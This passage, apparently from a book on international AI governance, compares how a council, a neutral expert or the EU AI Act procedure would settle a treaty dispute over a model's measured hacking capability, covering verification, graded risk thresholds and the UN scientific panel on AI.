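The proposals for the United States and China that Reuters reported in September have the same gap. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two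 governments could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The Straits Times mentions no body that would decide whether a country had crossed one of these lines. Beijing could use the hotline to tell Washington that an attack was an accident, but the hotline would not give Washington a way to verify the claim.

*Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting what the models could do. This would leave less to decide, because a dispute would be about whether a country had declared a run, which logs and power records can help to answer. The article still expects trouble, because better monitoring reveals more secrets, governments respond by restricting it, and domestic opponents use the remaining doubt to demand more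 monitoring.

Other researchers have focused on how to produce evidence. Scher and colleagues cite *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) for their plan to locate and monitor AI chips. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims that somebody can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Any of these methods could supply a finding of fact, but two governments that read the evidence differently would still need someone to decide between them.

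*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which models trained with more than a set amount of computation would undergo audits. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Having the same network measure and judge the risks would be quick, but it would need a rule for cases in which its members disagreed, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did when they tested the same Llama model.

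### One line or several levels

Under a ban with a single threshold, a company's right to sell its model can depend on a small difference in measurement, such as 49% versus 51%. The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong favours graded risk levels instead. With grades, duties would become stricter as a model's score rose, for example from outside testing to restricted access, with a ban only at the highest level.

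Using several levels would narrow the dispute between State A and State B. Suppose the treaty set boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. State A's figure of 6 in 10 would put the model in the third level, and State B's figure of 3 in 10 would put it in the second. The two states would be arguing about whether the company had to restrict access, and State B could give way without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

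Grades also create more boundaries to dispute. With 150 runs, a measured rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way near 50%, and by about 7 near 25% or 75%. If the only line is at 50%, only models with true rates between about 42% and 58% are hard to classify, but with lines at 25%, 50% and 75%, the uncertain ranges cover about 44 of the 100 points. Disputes would be more frequent but less serious, which seems better if they are settled quickly, but not if each takes as long as those over the Indus dams.

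In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao puts more weight on definite limits and wants China and the United States to define and mutually recognise security "red lines". The two approaches are compatible, since a red line could be the top level of a graded scale, and Xiao also supports Sisson's suggestion of starting with a hierarchy of risks. A single line suits some dangers better than others. It works well for the authority to launch a nuclear weapon, which an AI system either has or doesn't have, but less well for skill at breaking into networks, which comes in degrees.

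### The UN panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation.

The panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Its mandate covers only non-military uses. It has no power to demand a model's weights or to declare that a state has broken a rule.

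The panel could still influence a dispute. If its last report had concluded that testers routinely underestimate hacking ability when they use simple harnesses, State B would find it harder to defend a low score obtained with one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly assesses research without ruling on whether any country has kept its promises. An annual report would come too late for an argument about a particular model, but it would be a fairly good place to set out beforehand what competent elicitation involves. American objections to the panel would limit its authority in any dispute involving the United States.

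### The EU procedure

The European Union has come closest to a working procedure, but it applies to companies, not states. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

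The company can contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such risks despite meeting the condition. The company must make that case itself, and the classification stands unless the Commission is persuaded. The Commission can also classify a model that used less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Computation therefore decides most cases easily, and capability matters for exceptions in both directions.

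The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through the company's interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models date from August 2026.

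A company whose model the Commission has classified on its own initiative, or after an alert, can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. By then it may have replaced the model. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts within two months. Filing a case does not suspend the decision, though the judges can order a suspension. On complex technical questions, the judges usually look for clear errors and check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, without redoing the assessment. This resembles the WTO's test for scientific evidence and leaves the Commission considerable freedom in choosing how to test.

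The procedure works because the Commission controls access to a large market, which lets it act against a Chinese or American company without the consent of either government. Because the Commission's power doesn't depend on their consent, other governments have no reason to accept the result. If the Commission classified a model from State B as dangerous, the ruling would bind the company only in the EU. State B could call the ruling protectionism, as the United States and Canada did when the EU banned hormone-treated beef.

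### Eighteen days in June

National governments can move much faster. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and they stayed withdrawn for 18 days.

Anthropic is an American company, so the US government did not need another state's vote. It could not have given the same order to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. For a treaty, the episode is less useful as an example of procedure than as evidence that a company can take down a model it hosts itself and put it back within weeks.

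### State A and State B before three bodies

If the treaty in the hypothetical case used the fifteen-member council from the book's draft, the dispute could run as follows. State A complains on day 1, and State B answers on day 5 that its own laboratory measured only 3 in 10. If the council votes for an inspection on day 7, inspectors could be in the data centre on day 8. With four weeks for both sides' teams to find their best harness, one week for the final runs and a check of the logs, and another week for the council to debate and vote, the ruling would come after about seven weeks.

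That assumes nobody wastes time. The council has no deadline for either vote, and State B can argue about who the inspectors should be. The worst delay would probably come in the middle, when the council had to decide how much elicitation was fair, already knowing that State A's harness produced the higher score.

If the council consisted only of the United States and China, and one accused the other, the accused would answer on day 5. The accuser would then ask for an inspection, and the accused could refuse, which would end the formal procedure within about a week. Each country could then block the other's new training runs or act on its own evidence. If the accused were a third country, the two-member council might finish faster than the fifteen-member one because only two governments would have to agree.

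A neutral expert would not have to wait for a vote. If the treaty named the expert in advance, along with the elicitation rules and a right of access within 24 hours, testing could be finished in about six weeks. If the parties had to choose an expert after the complaint, the Indus cases suggest it could take years. State B might also argue that the question was a legal one. The expert could report only the success rate, and somebody else would have to decide whether State B was at fault.

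| Body | Where the case is most likely to stall | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Council of fifteen | Choosing inspectors and a fair harness, then finding a majority | About 7 weeks at best, with no deadline |
| Council of two, one member accused | The accused refuses an inspection | Stops after about a week |
| Neutral expert named in the treaty | State B says the question is legal | About 6 weeks at best, for the success rate only |
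| Neutral expert chosen after the complaint | Appointing the expert and agreeing on the expert's powers | 25 months at Baglihar |

The estimates for the council of fifteen and the expert named in the treaty are optimistic, and even if they hold, both processes would be slow by the industry's standards. In July 2026 OpenAI was still disputing how ARC Prize had scored GPT-5.6 Sol, and by September ARC Prize was publishing results for that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra. A case that began when State B's company released a model could end just as the company was replacing it.

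The dispute article in the book's draft does not require State B's company to withhold anything while the case is pending, so it could publish the weights weeks before the council rules.
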